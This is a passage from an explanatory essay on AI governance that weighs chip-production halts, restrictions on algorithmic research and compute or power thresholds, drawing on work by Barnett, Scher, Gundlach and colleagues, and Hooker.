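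Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival countries could verify it by satellite and by monitoring the factories' electricity use, without knowing what any chip was used for. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on existing chips or research. That is hard to reconcile with recent rates of progress, since algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would multiply effective compute 59,000-fold in ten years. The claim is plausible only if progress slows sharply once researchers stop getting more chips. The halt would also deprive everyone of the cheaper computing that new chips bring, including people whose work poses no danger.

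### Restricting research

Algorithmic progress is the main reason thresholds become obsolete, and only limits on research address it directly. If such limits stopped all algorithmic progress while chips kept improving, a tenfold margin would last almost seven years. If governments also froze chip efficiency, a threshold could last indefinitely. If the limits only halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the margin would last about 1.5 to 2.6 years, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 years without them.

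Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on algorithms for this reason. Barnett argues that some such restrictions would be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. That is true if algorithms improve as fast as the highest estimates, but at more likely rates, a power limit with at least a tenfold margin could last a year or two without restrictions on research.

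Officials could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett points out that only a small number of people can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments wouldn't let inspectors into their secret programs. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, monitoring people would achieve much less.

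The restrictions would also have much greater drawbacks than a power limit. They would restrict what scientists may study and publish, in a field where much of the work happens at universities. Barnett would target only research that makes AI more capable in general, but a method that halves the cost of training a dangerous model usually does the same for a harmless one. Many of these methods also reduce data centers' electricity use, which is what most supporters of power limits want. Barnett still considers control over algorithms almost impossible to regain once lost, because researchers cannot unlearn a published method.

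### Whether any threshold on computing can last

Some researchers doubt that limits on computation can keep AI developers apart for long, however often governments update them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up with the largest ones because extra compute brings diminishing returns. They start from a common formula for a model's loss, or prediction error, after C operations of training:

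loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

One analysis compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The gap between their models' losses peaks at about 0.2 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years because neither model's loss can fall below 1.7. With an older formula for the loss, the gap peaks after about ten years.

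A developer under a fixed power cap is in much the same position as the developer with the fixed budget. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on some developers would hold them back for several years and then matter less and less, even if other developers kept growing. Their data are mixed. The gap in test scores between the best models and cheap ones narrowed, but when they compared models by size, the gap stayed the same or grew.

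The gap in ability will probably last longer than the gap in loss. The formula describes models that learn from a fixed collection of human text, while reinforcement learning can teach skills that are not in the text. Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time. In Gundlach and colleagues' own model, the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

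*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers can improve a model with better data, distillation or more computation at the time of use. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models and catch harmless ones. The objection applies even more strongly to power limits, because power is a less direct measure of capability than training compute.

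Hooker recommended using other measures of risk along with compute thresholds that adjust as the field changes, for example by covering a set percentage of the most compute-intensive recent models. Such a rule would work well for choosing which models officials should examine, but it could not serve as a ceiling because the threshold would rise whenever developers trained larger models.
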